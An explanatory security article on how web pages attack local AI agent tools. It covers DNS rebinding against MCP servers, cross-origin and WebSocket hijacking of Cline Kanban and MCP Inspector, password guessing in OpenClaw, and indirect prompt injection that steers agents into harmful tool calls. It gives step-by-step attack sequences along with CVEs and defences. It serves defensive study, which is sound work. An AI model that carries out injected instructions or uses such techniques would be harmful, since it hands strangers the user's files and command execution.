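# DNS rebinding and prompt injection against AI agents with local tools and network access

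## How local agent tools work and why they trust the local machine

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, reads the results and continues until it finishes the task. Each action is a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, for example to read a file or run a command. The programs behind these tools often run on the user's computer, next to the files and accounts they work on. Some are small network services, which a developer may leave open to every program on the same computer without requiring a password.

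The same computer also runs a web browser, which runs code from every site the user visits. A hostile page can use the browser to send requests to the local service, mainly through DNS rebinding, in which the attacker changes the IP address for a domain after the browser has loaded a page from it. Agents also read web pages, so an attacker can put text on a page that gets the model to make the tool call itself.

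### One request, from the user to the tool and back

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol by which an AI application discovers and calls tools that separate programs offer. It is in wide use: Anthropic, in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), reported more than 400 million downloads a month of the software kits that developers use to build on it, four times as many as at the start of the year. (Automated builds download these kits over and over, so this is no count of users.)

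The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three components: hosts, clients and servers. The host is the AI application, such as a chat program or a code editor. It creates an internal MCP client for each MCP server, which is a program that offers tools, and each client connects to only that server. The server may run in a data centre or on the user's laptop, since "server" here means only that the program answers requests.

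Suppose a user asks an agent what time the flight in their travel notes leaves. Before the question arrives, the client has already sent the server a request named `tools/list`, and the server has returned a name, a description and an argument format for each tool. The host then merges the tools of all connected servers into one registry and shows it to the model, according to an overview from the Model Context Protocol project. The model reads the question and the registry and produces a tool call. The host intercepts the call, finds the server that offers the tool and has the right client send a message like this one, in the format that the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out:

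```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "read_file",
    "arguments": { "path": "notes/lisbon.md" }
  }
}
```

A real message also carries the protocol version and a list of what the client supports. The server opens the file and sends back a result with the same `id` and the file's text in a `content` field. The host adds that text to the model's context, the running text it uses to produce its next output. The model then answers the user or issues another call.

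One of the protocol's design principles is that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation, which stays with the host. This protects the user's privacy, but the server receives only a function name and arguments, so it cannot check whether the user wanted a given file opened. Any such check has to happen in the host. Under the specification, the model may call tools automatically and a human "should" be able to refuse a call, but the protocol does not prescribe how the host asks for approval.

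### Two ways to carry the message

A transport is the channel between client and server. MCP has two standard transports. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) explains that a message means the same on both. For security, the important difference between them is who can deliver a message.

In the stdio transport (short for "standard input and output"), the client starts the server as a subprocess, writes requests to its input and reads replies from its output, one message per line. The Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) says there is "no header layer", so everything is in the message body. The transport also has no network address, so a script on a web page has nothing to connect to. The Model Context Protocol project's security guidance therefore recommends stdio for local servers, to limit access to just the client. This protection comes from the private channel, so if a developer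 runs the same line-by-line format over an ordinary network connection, other programs can reach the server again.

Under the Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* specification, the server is an independent process that listens on a port, a numbered entry point through which a machine accepts network connections. HTTP is the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. The server offers a single web address, and the client sends each message there as its own POST, the kind of HTTP request that submits data. This design is useful even on one computer because several applications can share one running server, and the developer can later move the same program to a remote machine.

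Since the Model Context Protocol revision of 28 July 2026, a client can call a tool over HTTP with a single well-formed POST. The previous version required the client to open a session first (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

### Why 127.0.0.1 looks safe

A program that listens on a port also binds to one or more network addresses, which determine where it accepts connections. The address 127.0.0.1, usually also named `localhost`, is the loopback address, which a machine uses to connect to itself. Traffic to it never leaves the computer, so other machines on the same network cannot connect. Binding to 0.0.0.0 opens the port on all of the machine's network interfaces, so other machines on the network can connect unless a firewall blocks them. The MCP specification recommends binding local servers only to 127.0.0.1.

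Once a developer has done that, a password can seem redundant, and MCP's early use encouraged this view. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent software, MCP originally connected a single AI application to a local process over stdio. Descope, which sells login software and so has an interest in the matter, similarly says that early deployments ran client and server together in a controlled environment, where complex authorization had no purpose. Another of the protocol's design principles is that servers should be "extremely easy to build", and a password works against that, since someone has to generate it, store it and enter it in every client.

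The Model Context Protocol does not require servers to authenticate their callers. Its *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional and directs stdio servers to take any credentials they need from their environment instead. Servers using Streamable HTTP "should" have authentication, which is weaker in a standard than "must". The tools specification also includes design advice for servers that do not authenticate their callers.

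A loopback address identifies the machine but not the program that is connecting, so a tool server cannot tell from the address whether a connection from 127.0.0.1 comes from the MCP client, a backup utility or a browser tab. For most programs this hardly matters. A backup utility that the user has installed can typically read the user's files already, so access to a file-reading tool gives it little more. Browsers, however, routinely run code written by strangers and are designed to keep that code away from the user's files. An open tool server on the loopback address can give that code the access that the browser withholds. According to the project's security guidance, the server runs with the same privileges as the client that started it.

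### What a browser allows a page to do

Barth (2011) observes in the internet standard *The Web Origin Concept* that browsers act on behalf of remote parties all the time. They follow redirects from servers and run scripts from sites the user has never heard of. A rule called the same-origin policy keeps those sites apart.

An origin is the combination of scheme, host name and port in a web address. `http://example.com/` and `http://example.com/path/file` share an origin, but changing the scheme to `https`, the port to 8080 or the host to `www.example.com` gives a different one. Browsers don't consider the machine's numerical address when they compare origins. They look it up separately in the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that turns names into addresses. Barth lists this reliance on DNS among the policy's systemic weaknesses, and DNS rebinding exploits it.

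The same-origin policy generally lets a page send a request to another origin but stops its script from reading the reply. *Same Origin Policy*, a page from W3C, the web's main standards body, explains that a ban on sending would also ban links between sites, without which there would be no web. A script on `https://news.example` can therefore make the browser send some kinds of request to `http://127.0.0.1:8000`, though the browser withholds the reply. This protects secrets but doesn't prevent harm caused by the request itself, such as deleting a file. Some browsers now also ask for the user's permission before a public page contacts a local address.

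Cross-Origin Resource Sharing (CORS) lets a server relax the ban on reading. The server adds an `Access-Control-Allow-Origin` header, a labelled line sent with an HTTP message, to its reply. The header gives the origin whose pages may read the reply, or an asterisk to allow all origins. If a local tool server sends an asterisk, pages from any site may read its replies, at least for requests without cookies or other browser-held credentials.

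CORS also restricts what a page can send, through the preflight request. Before certain cross-origin requests, the browser sends an OPTIONS request listing the method and unusual headers of the real request, which it sends only if the server's reply permits them. According to Mozilla's MDN guide *Cross-Origin Resource Sharing (CORS)*, the requests that skip this step are roughly those that an ordinary HTML form could produce, meaning a GET or POST with no custom headers and one of three content types, including plain text. Forms could submit such requests to any site before scripts could, so the designers of CORS assumed that anyone writing a server must already defend against them. That assumption is fair for the operator of a public website, but less so for someone who writes a small local tool and never expects a browser to call it.

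A correct MCP request is not exempt from a CORS preflight, because its content type is `application/json` and the current specification requires extra headers for the protocol version and the method name. If a page on another origin tries to send one, the browser sends a preflight first, and it sends the tool call only if the server approves. A server loses this protection if it also accepts requests with a plain-text content type and no extra headers, since browsers send those without a preflight. DNS rebinding also avoids the preflight, because it makes the browser treat the page and the server as the same origin.

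Two headers give the server some information about where a request comes from. In the example above they would read:

```http
Host: 127.0.0.1:8000
Origin: https://news.example
```

Every HTTP/1.1 request must have a Host header, which contains the host and port to which the browser is sending the request (MDN, *Host header*). The browser copies the host from the web address, so if a page uses a domain name that resolves to 127.0.0.1, the header contains the domain name rather than the IP address. Browsers do not let a page's script set this header, so a hostile page cannot use a script to insert a false value.

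The Origin header identifies the site whose page caused the request. It contains a scheme, a host and, where needed, a port, but never the rest of the page's address. According to the reference site http.dev, browsers send it with CORS requests and POSTs but omit it when a page makes a GET request to its own origin. Programs that are not browsers don't have to send it, so its absence proves little. The MCP specification requires servers on Streamable HTTP to validate the header when it is present, specifically to prevent DNS rebinding.

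### When the agent itself carries the request

Like a browser, an agent runs on the user's machine with the user's access and takes in material from strangers, but it has nothing like the same-origin policy to keep that material separate. When a tool fetches a web page, the page's text enters the same context as the user's question, and the model works from all of it.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that an agent will read, such as a web page, email or shared document, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. It is called indirect because the attacker never communicates with the agent directly. For example, a user who asks for a comparison of hotel prices may send the agent to a page containing instructions to open a private file. The shared tool registry makes this worse because hostile text fetched by one server's web tool can lead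 the model to call another server's file-reading tool, even though the two servers have no connection with each other.

The file server treats such a call as valid because it comes from the right client over the right channel, with the right password if there is one. Stdio's privacy helps against a web page's script, but not against this kind of call.

This kind of failure has long been known in computer security as the confused deputy problem, in which someone gets a program to use authority that they lack themselves. The browser is the deputy when a page's script reaches a local service through it, because the browser can connect to the user's loopback address and the attacker's own machine cannot. The agent is the deputy when injected text steers it. MCP's security guidance uses the term more narrowly, for an attack that exploits a user's earlier consent to an intermediary server to gain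 access to the user's account with an outside service.

Barth describes a related flaw in the same-origin policy, called "ambient authority". The browser grants power to content based on the address it came from, regardless of which objects the content has a legitimate reason to use. A tool server that accepts every request from 127.0.0.1 has a similar flaw, because it grants access based on the machine the request came from. Requiring a password would prevent much of this problem with browser requests, since a page's script normally can't get the password. But an agent needs the password to do its job, and will also use it when following instructions injected by an attacker.

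An attacker on the web therefore has three routes to a tool or service on the user's machine:

- A script on a hostile page causes the browser to send requests to the local service, with DNS rebinding or without it.
- The attacker gets the agent's own fetching tool to request a local address, which makes the tool a relay into the machine (server-side request forgery, or SSRF).
- Text that the agent reads persuades the model to issue the harmful call through its ordinary MCP client.

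## How DNS rebinding lets a web page call a local tool server

The same-origin policy limits what a hostile page can send to a local server and stops the page's script from reading the server's replies. DNS rebinding gets around both restrictions by pointing the attacker's domain name at the user's machine, so that the browser treats the local server as part of the attacker's website.

### The attack step by step

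Suppose a developer runs an MCP server on 127.0.0.1:8000. It offers the `read_file` tool from the earlier example over plain HTTP, requires no password and ignores the Host and Origin headers. The attacker owns the domain `rebind.example` and runs its DNS server, as well as a web server at the public address 203.0.113.10, also on port 8000.

Duma (2025), in *Private by Design or Exposed by Default?*, a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University in the Netherlands, describes the classic sequence. Applied to this example, it runs as follows:

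1. The developer follows a link to `http://rebind.example:8000/`. The browser asks for the domain's address, and the attacker's DNS server returns 203.0.113.10, marked as valid for only a few seconds.
2. The browser connects to 203.0.113.10 on port 8000 and loads a page containing a script. The page's origin is `http://rebind.example:8000`.
3. The attacker's DNS server switches its answer to 127.0.0.1. The script waits until the first answer has expired and then requests a path on its own site. The browser looks up the name again and receives the new address.
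4. The browser opens a new connection, this time to port 8000 on the developer's own machine, where the MCP server is listening.
5. The script sends a tool call over that connection, asking for a file.
6. The MCP server opens the file and returns its text. The browser passes the reply to the script, which sends it on to another server that the attacker controls.

Only the address changes between the two lookups:

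| | First lookup | Second lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Web address in the script | `http://rebind.example:8000` | `http://rebind.example:8000` |
| Page's origin | `http://rebind.example:8000` | `http://rebind.example:8000` |
| DNS answer | 203.0.113.10 | 127.0.0.1 |
| Program that receives the request | Attacker's web server | Developer's MCP server |

The tool call in step 5 reaches the MCP server with these headers, among others:

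```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: rebind.example:8000
Origin: http://rebind.example:8000
Content-Type: application/json
```

The request body is an ordinary `tools/call` message with a file path the attacker chose. The Host and Origin headers both contain the attacker's domain, because the web address and the page's origin have not changed. A server can therefore recognise the request as foreign by checking these headers, but not by checking only the connection, which comes from its own machine.

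After rebinding, the page sends this request without a preflight and can read the reply, whatever the server's CORS settings. Duma notes that browsers treat all the addresses behind one name as the same origin, even when they belong to different parties.

Because the attacker's script can read replies, it can first send `tools/list` to learn which tools the server offers and what arguments they take. It can also open the session required by servers that use the older version of MCP.

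The web page's request reaches the tool server without passing through the MCP client, the host application or the model. So if the host normally asks the user before it opens a file, that question never appears.

The attacker can also choose requests during the attack instead of writing them all in advance. Singularity of Origin, a free testing tool from the security firm NCC Group, keeps a separate connection open between the page and the attacker's server, on a different port. As long as the tab stays open, the attacker can use that connection to send requests to the local server and see each reply.

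### Getting the browser to use the second address

Step 3 depends on timing. Every DNS answer comes with a time-to-live (TTL), the number of seconds for which programs may cache (store and reuse) it. Caching saves the browser from looking up the same name for every request. The attacker controls the TTL for their own domain and sets it very low.

A low TTL does not guarantee a quick switch, because browsers may cache a DNS answer for longer than its TTL. FireDrill, a tool by Dai and Resig that Duma describes, floods the browser's DNS cache so that the browser looks up the attacker's domain again sooner.

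A faster variant needs no second lookup. DNS allows a name to have several addresses, each in its own entry, called an A record. Large websites use this to spread their traffic and to keep working when one machine fails. The attacker's DNS server returns two A records together, one for the attacker's web server at 203.0.113.10 and one for the user's own machine at 127.0.0.1. Most browsers try the first address and load the page from it. The attacker's web server then refuses any further connection from that visitor, and the browser falls back to the second address, as it normally does when a server fails. In some browsers this takes about a second.

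Attackers can also use 0.0.0.0 as the second address. On Linux and macOS, connections to it go to the local machine. Fox-IT's *State of DNS Rebinding in 2023* reported that this address bypassed the local network protections Chrome had at the time.

NCC Group has measured successful rebinding in as little as three seconds. Duma's attacks took 7 to 15 seconds from page load, including the time to identify the local program and send it requests. Duma cites research in which people spent between 9 and 121.5 seconds on pages other than news pages, depending on the device and the setting. Many ordinary visits would therefore be long enough, and an attacker can prolong a visit with a device such as a download countdown.

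### What the attack needs

The attack in the example works only if all of these conditions hold:

- The attacker's page and the local server use the same port number, because the port is part of the origin. This is a small obstacle, since most programs have a well-known default port and the attacker can serve pages on several ports.
- The local server accepts plain HTTP.
- The server does not require a password, key or other credential.
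- The server does not reject requests whose Host or Origin header contains an unfamiliar name.
- The page stays open until the switch has happened and the script has done its work.

The user must also be running the server, and the browser must allow the connection. When Duma wrote in June 2025, browsers had no protection that reliably prevented rebinding. Some browsers now show permission prompts that may stop it.

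The attack depends on plain HTTP because HTTPS uses Transport Layer Security (TLS), which requires the server to prove that it holds a valid certificate for the name the browser requested. Suppose the attacker serves the page from `https://rebind.example:8000`. The first connection works, since anyone can get a certificate for a domain they own. After the switch, the browser connects to the MCP server and still expects a certificate for `rebind.example`. The MCP server either uses only plain HTTP and cannot complete the TLS exchange, or has a certificate for some other name, such as `localhost`. Either way, the connection fails before the browser sends the tool call.

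The script cannot go back to plain HTTP either, because changing the scheme would make the local server a different origin. The attacker therefore has to serve the page over plain HTTP from the start, and the local server has to accept plain HTTP too. This is why Duma suggests that users turn on their browser's HTTPS-only mode. TLS does not protect every browser. Developers often configure automated browsers to ignore certificate errors, for instance, and such a browser would accept the wrong certificate.

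Authentication stops the attack because the page does not have the credential, even if the user has already logged in to the local program through the same browser. For example, Open WebUI, a chat interface for local models, stores its login in a cookie that belongs to `localhost`. The rebound page sends its requests to `rebind.example`, so the browser does not attach the cookie, and Open WebUI rejects them. The browser treats the page and the local program as the same origin only under the attacker's name, so the page cannot access anything the browser has stored under `localhost`.

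### From Java applets to Ollama

According to Duma, Princeton's Secure Internet Programming group discovered DNS rebinding in 1996 in Java applets, small programs that web pages could contain. An attacker could use it to scan and attack machines behind a company's firewall.

In 2007 Jackson, Barth and colleagues analysed several variants of DNS rebinding. The usual defence at the time was DNS pinning, in which the browser keeps using the first address it received for a name. They found that pinning often failed in the browsers of the day and proposed, among other remedies, that servers check the Host header. Later researchers used the attack against home devices, including Google Home speakers, Roku televisions and Wi-Fi thermostats. These devices accepted HTTP commands from anything on the home network, much as local AI tools accept them from anything on their own machine.

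*Technical Advisory* (Doussot, 2024) described a DNS rebinding flaw in Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer. The flaw is listed as CVE-2024-28224 in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. Ollama's local interface required no authentication and did not check the Host header, so a web page could use rebinding to gain full access to it. The page could then send prompts to the user's models, delete them or overload the machine.

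The attack could also steal files, although Ollama had no function for reading files to a caller. Doussot combined two ordinary features. One built a new model from parts that included a file on the user's disk, and the other uploaded a model to a registry, a server for sharing models. An attacker could name a private file as one of the parts and their own server as the registry, and so receive the file. Functions that look harmless individually can thus give a web page more access than their developers intended, and the same may be true of an MCP server's tools.

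NCC Group reported the flaw to Ollama on 8 March 2024. Ollama added a fix to its public code the same day and released the corrected version, 0.1.29, on 14 March. Doussot also noted that the victim can be an automated browser that runs on a server and loads the hostile page while collecting web pages.

### Tests of local model programs

To find out how common this weakness was, Duma chose 14 programs in February and March 2025, mainly by their popularity on GitHub. All were for running or chatting with language models on one's own computer. The first checks included sending each server a request with a foreign name in the Host header to see whether it answered. Duma then attacked live copies on Linux and Windows, nearly all in their default configuration, using DNS rebinding and direct cross-origin requests.

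Eight of the 14 were exploitable by at least one of the two methods. In all eight, a web page could list the user's models and run prompts on them. Some gave away much more:

- Jan AI and Text Generation WebUI exposed private conversations.
- GPT4All summarised the user's own documents for the attacker, if the user had linked them to its server.
- LocalAI let the attacker install and delete models.

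Ten programs had been marked as vulnerable to rebinding in the first round. The two not included in the eight were LobeChat and NextChat. Duma could load their interfaces through the victim's browser, but they were empty because both programs keep their conversations in the browser's storage for `localhost`, which a page loaded from another hostname cannot read.

Only one program, Msty, checked the Host header by default, because it passes its requests to an Ollama server. Ollama had added the check after NCC Group's report a year earlier. The developers of Jan AI and Text Generation WebUI fixed the flaws in their programs after Duma contacted them.

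These figures describe default settings in early 2025, and the sample is too small and too hand-picked to give a rate for local AI software as a whole. Three of the programs, Jan AI, LM Studio and GPT4All, leave their server off until the user turns it on, which Duma did before testing. The programs serve models, so the results are only indirect evidence about MCP servers. But both kinds of program are small HTTP services on the loopback address, and their developers have usually made authentication optional.

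### Straiker's demonstration against MCP

Straiker, a company that sells security products for AI agents, published a demonstration against MCP servers in May 2025. Regalado (2025) calls the attack "MCP rebinding" in *Agentic Danger*. The victim visits `mcp.so.com`, which resembles the address of the MCP directory mcp.so, and the attacker rebinds the name to 127.0.0.1. The page then calls a tool on a local server that runs any command it receives. The server uses Server-Sent Events (SSE), which streams messages over a long-lived HTTP connection and which MCP used before Streamable HTTP.

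According to Regalado, the command ran, but CORS prevented the page from reading the reply. He rightly argues that this hardly protects the user, because the command itself can send data to the attacker. In his example, it sends the machine's environment variables, where developers often store keys to paid services.

But his account of CORS does not fit DNS rebinding. GitHub's *Localhost dangers* describes CORS as a way for a server to allow other origins. After a successful rebinding, the page and the local server have the same origin, so the browser lets the script read the reply without checking CORS. GitHub's *DNS rebinding attacks explained* therefore describes rebinding as an attack "without CORS".

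Other details in Regalado's account support the same conclusion. He writes that the page sent its request to `http://localhost:8000`, which is a different origin from `mcp.so.com`. He also writes that the request reached the local server because the browser had already established a connection. But an open connection to the attacker's web server stays with that server even if the DNS record changes, so rebinding requires a new connection. The CORS error most likely occurred because his page contacted `localhost` by name, as an ordinary cross-origin request, and the browser applied its usual rules.

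In a second demonstration, Regalado set out to eavesdrop on Everything, a server that the MCP project provides for testing clients. One of its tools prints the environment variables. He had to change the server to allow any origin before his page could read its messages. That change by itself opens the server to every site on the web, and a page using DNS rebinding would not need it.

The mistake could lead a developer to think strict CORS settings are enough to protect a server, because Regalado also reports that a standard request from the page triggered a preflight and that the attack failed when the server could not answer it. But a page that uses DNS rebinding triggers no preflight and can read every reply. His main recommendations, to require authentication even on localhost and to validate the Origin header, are sound defenses against both kinds of request.

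### Flaws in agent tools

Several vendors have since confirmed rebinding flaws in software that agents use. Jonathan Leitschuh found one in Microsoft's Playwright MCP, which lets an agent operate a web browser. MITRE (2026), which maintains the CVE catalogue, lists all versions before 0.0.40 as vulnerable under CVE-2025-9611, with a severity of 7.2 out of 10. The title of GitLab's *CVE-2025-9611* (2026) describes the result as access to "All Server Tools", so a page in the user's own browser could have sent commands to the browser that the agent controls.

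The CVE entry attributes the flaw to a missing check of the Origin header, but according to the security company Miggo, Microsoft's patch checks the Host header and rejects requests for names not on an allowlist. Either check would stop the request in the worked example, since both headers contain `rebind.example`.

The database company Neo4j had a similar problem with its Cypher MCP server, which lets an agent query a Neo4j database. In versions 0.2.2 to 0.3.1, a hostile page could call the server's tools if the user stayed on the page long enough. Neo4j told users to upgrade to version 0.4.0 or switch to stdio.

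OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, describes Neo4j's fix as "CORS Middleware" that blocks all web-based access by default. The name alone doesn't show that the fix stops rebinding, for the same reason that Straiker's account is wrong. If the middleware only omits the CORS headers that permit reading, a rebound page can still call the tools and read the replies. To stop rebinding, the server has to refuse the page's requests.

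Coder's AgentAPI is an HTTP interface to coding agents such as Claude Code, Goose and Aider, rather than an MCP server. MITRE's *AgentAPI exposed user chat history via a DNS rebinding attack* (2025) reports that in version 0.3.3 and earlier, a web page could fetch the user's conversation history with the agent. This history can contain secret keys, file contents and unpublished work. The attack depends on reading the server's reply, so it would have been impossible if CORS protected rebound servers as Regalado describes.

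Coder fixed the flaw in version 0.4.0 by checking both Origin and Host, according to CIRCL (2025), Luxembourg's computer emergency centre. Evan Harris, a researcher who publishes at mcpsec.dev, reported this flaw and the one in Neo4j's server.

Some tools let an attacker reach machines other than the user's. The MCP server for Burp Suite, a program for testing website security, includes a tool that sends HTTP requests to any address. Vulners' *DNS Rebinding SSRF in Burp Suite MCP Server Enables Internal Network Access* reports that a hostile site could use rebinding to call this tool and contact other machines on the internal network.

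Many developers build their servers with one of MCP's official software development kits (SDKs), whose defaults left some of those servers exposed. The TypeScript kit did not turn on rebinding protection by default until version 1.24.0. The Rust kit has rejected unfamiliar Host headers by default since version 1.4, according to a GCVE advisory for dynoxide, a database program built with an earlier version of the kit.

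### How often it appears, and whether attackers have used it

In *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, He, Patel and Wang (2026) tried to count the known flaws in MCP software. They searched CVE catalogue entries from January 2025 to February 2026 for "MCP" and "Model Context Protocol" and found 119 records. Many concerned something else with the same initials, such as a computer chip component. After they removed these, duplicates and incomplete records, 24 confirmed MCP vulnerabilities remained.

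Two of the 24 were DNS rebinding flaws, one in the TypeScript kit and one in Playwright MCP. Sixteen were command injection, path traversal or remote code execution, which typically happen when a program passes unchecked input to a command or a file path. Rebinding is therefore a small share of the flaws researchers have reported in MCP software, but an attacker could also use a rebound page to send such input to a server that otherwise only local programs can reach.

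The true number of rebinding flaws is higher than two. The list omits Neo4j's entry, which dates from September 2025 and has "MCP server" in its title. It also omits AgentAPI's, as expected, because that entry's description does not mention MCP. He and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset is small and incomplete, and leaves out flaws that developers fixed without announcing them. Counting entries also gives a flaw in a shared kit the same weight as a flaw in a single server, even though a flaw in the kit can affect every project built on it.

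Their paper gives two inconsistent descriptions of the attack on the TypeScript kit. In one passage, a web page reaches a local MCP server, as in the worked example. In a later case study, the MCP client follows the attacker's domain to an internal address. The first description fits the flaw, which left servers unprotected against requests from browsers.

The official records contain no sign that anyone has used these flaws in attacks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) adds a note on exploitation to many CVE entries. For Playwright MCP and AgentAPI the note is "poc", meaning that someone has published a proof of concept. For Neo4j's server it is "none", according to GCVE's *Neo4j Cypher MCP server is vulnerable to DNS rebinding attacks* (2025). The Playwright flaw is also absent from CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, according to Genevois Informatique's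 *Microsoft Playwright MCP Server < 0.0.40 DNS Rebinding via Missing Origin Header Validation* (2026). The "real-world attack scenarios" in *Understanding and Defending Against the Model Context Protocol DNS Rebind Attack*, which the security company Varonis published in March 2026, are hypothetical.

This is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because CISA wrote its notes on Playwright MCP and AgentAPI within a day of each entry's publication, so they don't cover later attacks. Victims may also find few traces of an attack, since the requests come from the user's own browser, over a connection that never leaves the machine, and stop when the user closes the tab. Neo4j advises anyone who suspects an attack to search the server's logs for requests whose Origin header differs from the server's own origin, but this works only if the server was logging that header.

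## How web pages reach local agents without DNS rebinding

DNS rebinding lets a page read a local server's replies, but the attacker has to run a DNS server for their own domain, match the local server's port and keep the victim on the page for several seconds. Two simpler methods have none of these requirements and let a page on any website contact the local address directly. The page can send an ordinary cross-origin request that causes harm before the browser withholds the reply, or it can open a WebSocket, a lasting two-way connection that the same-origin policy does not block.

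| | Cross-origin HTTP request | WebSocket | Request after DNS rebinding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker needs | Any web page | Any web page | A domain and its DNS server |
| Browser sends a preflight | For some requests | No | No |
| Page can read the reply | Only if the server's CORS headers allow it | Yes | Yes |

### Requests that work without a reply

Cross-site request forgery (CSRF) is an attack that relies only on a request's effect, so the attacker doesn't need to read the reply. Suppose a local tool deletes a file whenever it receives a GET request with the file's name in the web address. A page on any site can use that address as the source of an image. When the browser tries to load the image, it sends the request and the tool deletes the file. The attacker has to know the format of the request in advance, but this is easy to find out for open-source software with a default port.

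MCP servers that follow the specification are hard to attack in this way because a tool call triggers a preflight. Programs built around MCP servers may use other request formats, as MCP Inspector did.

MCP Inspector is Anthropic's official program for testing MCP servers. Its web interface runs in the developer's browser, and its proxy listens on port 6277 and passes messages between the interface and the server under test. If that server uses stdio, the proxy also starts it, using a command and arguments that the interface puts in the URL of a request. Before version 0.14.1, the proxy required no authentication, so a page on any site could send the same kind of request with its own command.

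Lumelsky (2025), in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector*, demonstrated the attack for the security company Oligo. The page sent its request to 0.0.0.0, which Chromium-based browsers and Firefox still allowed, and the proxy ran the command on the developer's machine. DNS rebinding also worked but was unnecessary. The stdio transport does not keep web pages out if a network service starts stdio servers on request. Here the page could start any program, which is more than most MCP tools allow.

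Lumelsky reported the flaw on 18 April 2025 and learned that Anthropic had already received a report of it on 26 March. GitLab's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), dated 13 June, credits Rémy Marot of the security company Tenable. Tenable said the program was downloaded more than 38,000 times a week. Some developers may have run the proxy without choosing to, because the `mcp dev` command in the Python kit's quickstart guide starts it automatically.

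Version 0.14.1 added a session token, a secret that the proxy requires from its callers, and a list of allowed origins. Lumelsky writes that the origin check completely blocks the attack from public websites. But the token is stronger protection, because browsers normally send no Origin header when a page loads an image, and a server that accepts requests without that header would let the image request through.

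### Why the server has to check WebSocket connections

Agent tools often use WebSockets to show output while the agent is working, since either side can send a message at any time. The connection begins as an HTTP request to switch protocols. If a page on `https://news.example` opens one to a local server, the request includes these headers:

```http
GET /ws HTTP/1.1
Host: 127.0.0.1:8000
Origin: https://news.example
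Connection: Upgrade
Upgrade: websocket
```

If the server accepts the WebSocket connection, it replies with status 101, and the page's script can then send messages and read the answers. Layani (2026), in *Hijacking the Agent*, explains that the browser sends no preflight and does not check the reply for an `Access-Control-Allow-Origin` header. The browser sends the page's origin in the `Origin` header and leaves the decision to the server. Under the WebSocket standard, servers "SHOULD" validate the `Origin` header. If a server does not, and requires no credential that the page lacks, any site can connect, an attack known as cross-site WebSocket hijacking.

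Luz (2026) says in *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent* that most WebSocket servers don't validate the header, but gives no figures. As of February 2026, a page served over HTTPS could open a WebSocket to the user's own machine without any prompt in Chrome, Edge and most configurations of Firefox. Safari blocked the connection because it was unencrypted.

Browsers block cross-origin HTTP requests that the server has not permitted, but only if the requests need a preflight. Luz also describes this blocking but omits the preflight condition. The attack on MCP Inspector used a request that needed no preflight, so replacing a WebSocket with plain HTTP does not by itself make a local server safe.

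### Cline Kanban: no check at all

Cline is an open-source coding agent. Its Kanban feature shows the agent's tasks on a board in the developer's browser, using a local server at 127.0.0.1:3484. Layani and Luz both work for Oasis Security, which sells access controls for AI agents. On 7 May 2026 Layani reported that version 0.1.59 of the server had three WebSocket endpoints, and that none of them checked the Origin header or required a credential. A hostile page could use them in sequence:

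1. The page connects to the first endpoint, and the server immediately sends a snapshot of the developer's work, including folder paths, task descriptions, code branches and messages from the agent.
2. The server continues to send updates, which include the identifiers of any tasks the agent is working on.
3. The page uses those identifiers to connect to the second endpoint, which passes whatever it receives to the agent's terminal as if the developer had typed it.
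4. The page sends an instruction followed by the code for the Enter key. The agent treats this as a message from its user and runs the command.

The third endpoint let the page stop the agent's tasks. Taking over the agent required an active task, but the first step worked whenever the Kanban server was running.

In step 4, the browser delivers the message and the agent carries it out with the developer's privileges. Unlike in indirect prompt injection, the text arrives through the user's own input channel. Training a model to ignore instructions in web pages would not help, since the model has no sign that this instruction came from one. According to Layani, Cline also ran commands by default without asking for approval.

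OSV's *GHSA-5c57-rqjx-35g2* (2026), a copy of the project's advisory, rates the flaw 9.6 out of 10. It recommends checking the Origin header and requiring a random session token, which the server would give only to its own interface.

Sources disagree about whether a fix exists. OSV's *CVE-2026-44211* (2026), published on 1 June, says no patch was publicly available. But Layani's post *Cross the Cline* (2026), last updated on 21 May, gives 0.1.66 as the fixed version. VPNCentral's *Critical Cline AI agent flaw lets websites hijack local developer sessions* supports this, reporting that the changelog for 0.1.66 lists Origin and Host validation. The CVE entry most likely repeats the advisory's original wording from early May.

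The same kind of flaw soon appeared in another part of the project. MITRE's *Cline* (2026), published on 8 July, describes cross-origin WebSocket hijacking in the Cline Hub dashboard.

### ClawJacked: guessing OpenClaw's password

A web page could get into OpenClaw even though it required a credential. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's machine and connects to messaging apps, calendars and files. Its central component, the gateway, is a WebSocket server on port 18789 of the loopback address. The dashboard, command-line program and phone apps connect to the gateway with either a long random token or a password the user chose.

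Luz described three weaknesses on 26 February 2026, and the press called the attack "ClawJacked". The first was an incomplete Origin check. Each client reports its type to the gateway, which checked the Origin header only for the dashboard and the web chat. The developers had considered the check unnecessary for other clients because they do not run in a browser. But a script on a web page could identify itself as the command-line program. The browser still sent the page's true origin, but the gateway did not check it.

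The script then needed the password. The gateway normally allowed a client 10 attempts a minute and locked it out for five minutes if it exceeded the limit. At 10 attempts a minute, a script would need almost 17 hours to try a list of 10,000 common passwords, with the page open throughout. But the gateway exempted connections from the loopback address, including those from a browser on the user's own machine. It did not count, slow down or record failed attempts from that address. In Luz's tests, a page made more than 300 guesses a second, enough to try the whole list in about half a minute.

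Luz concludes that a "human-chosen password does not stand a chance". This is fair for common passwords and those in word lists, but not for random ones. Trying every combination of even eight lower-case letters would take about 22 years at 300 guesses a second. OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026), which reproduces OpenClaw's advisory, therefore describes the flaw as serious but exploitable only if the user had a guessable password instead of a token and had the hostile page open.

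The third weakness was that the gateway approved pairing for local connections automatically and without notifying the user, although a new device normally needs the user's approval before it can use the gateway. Once the script had the password, it could therefore read conversations, send the agent instructions and change the gateway's settings. It could also create scheduled jobs, which would keep running after the user closed the tab.

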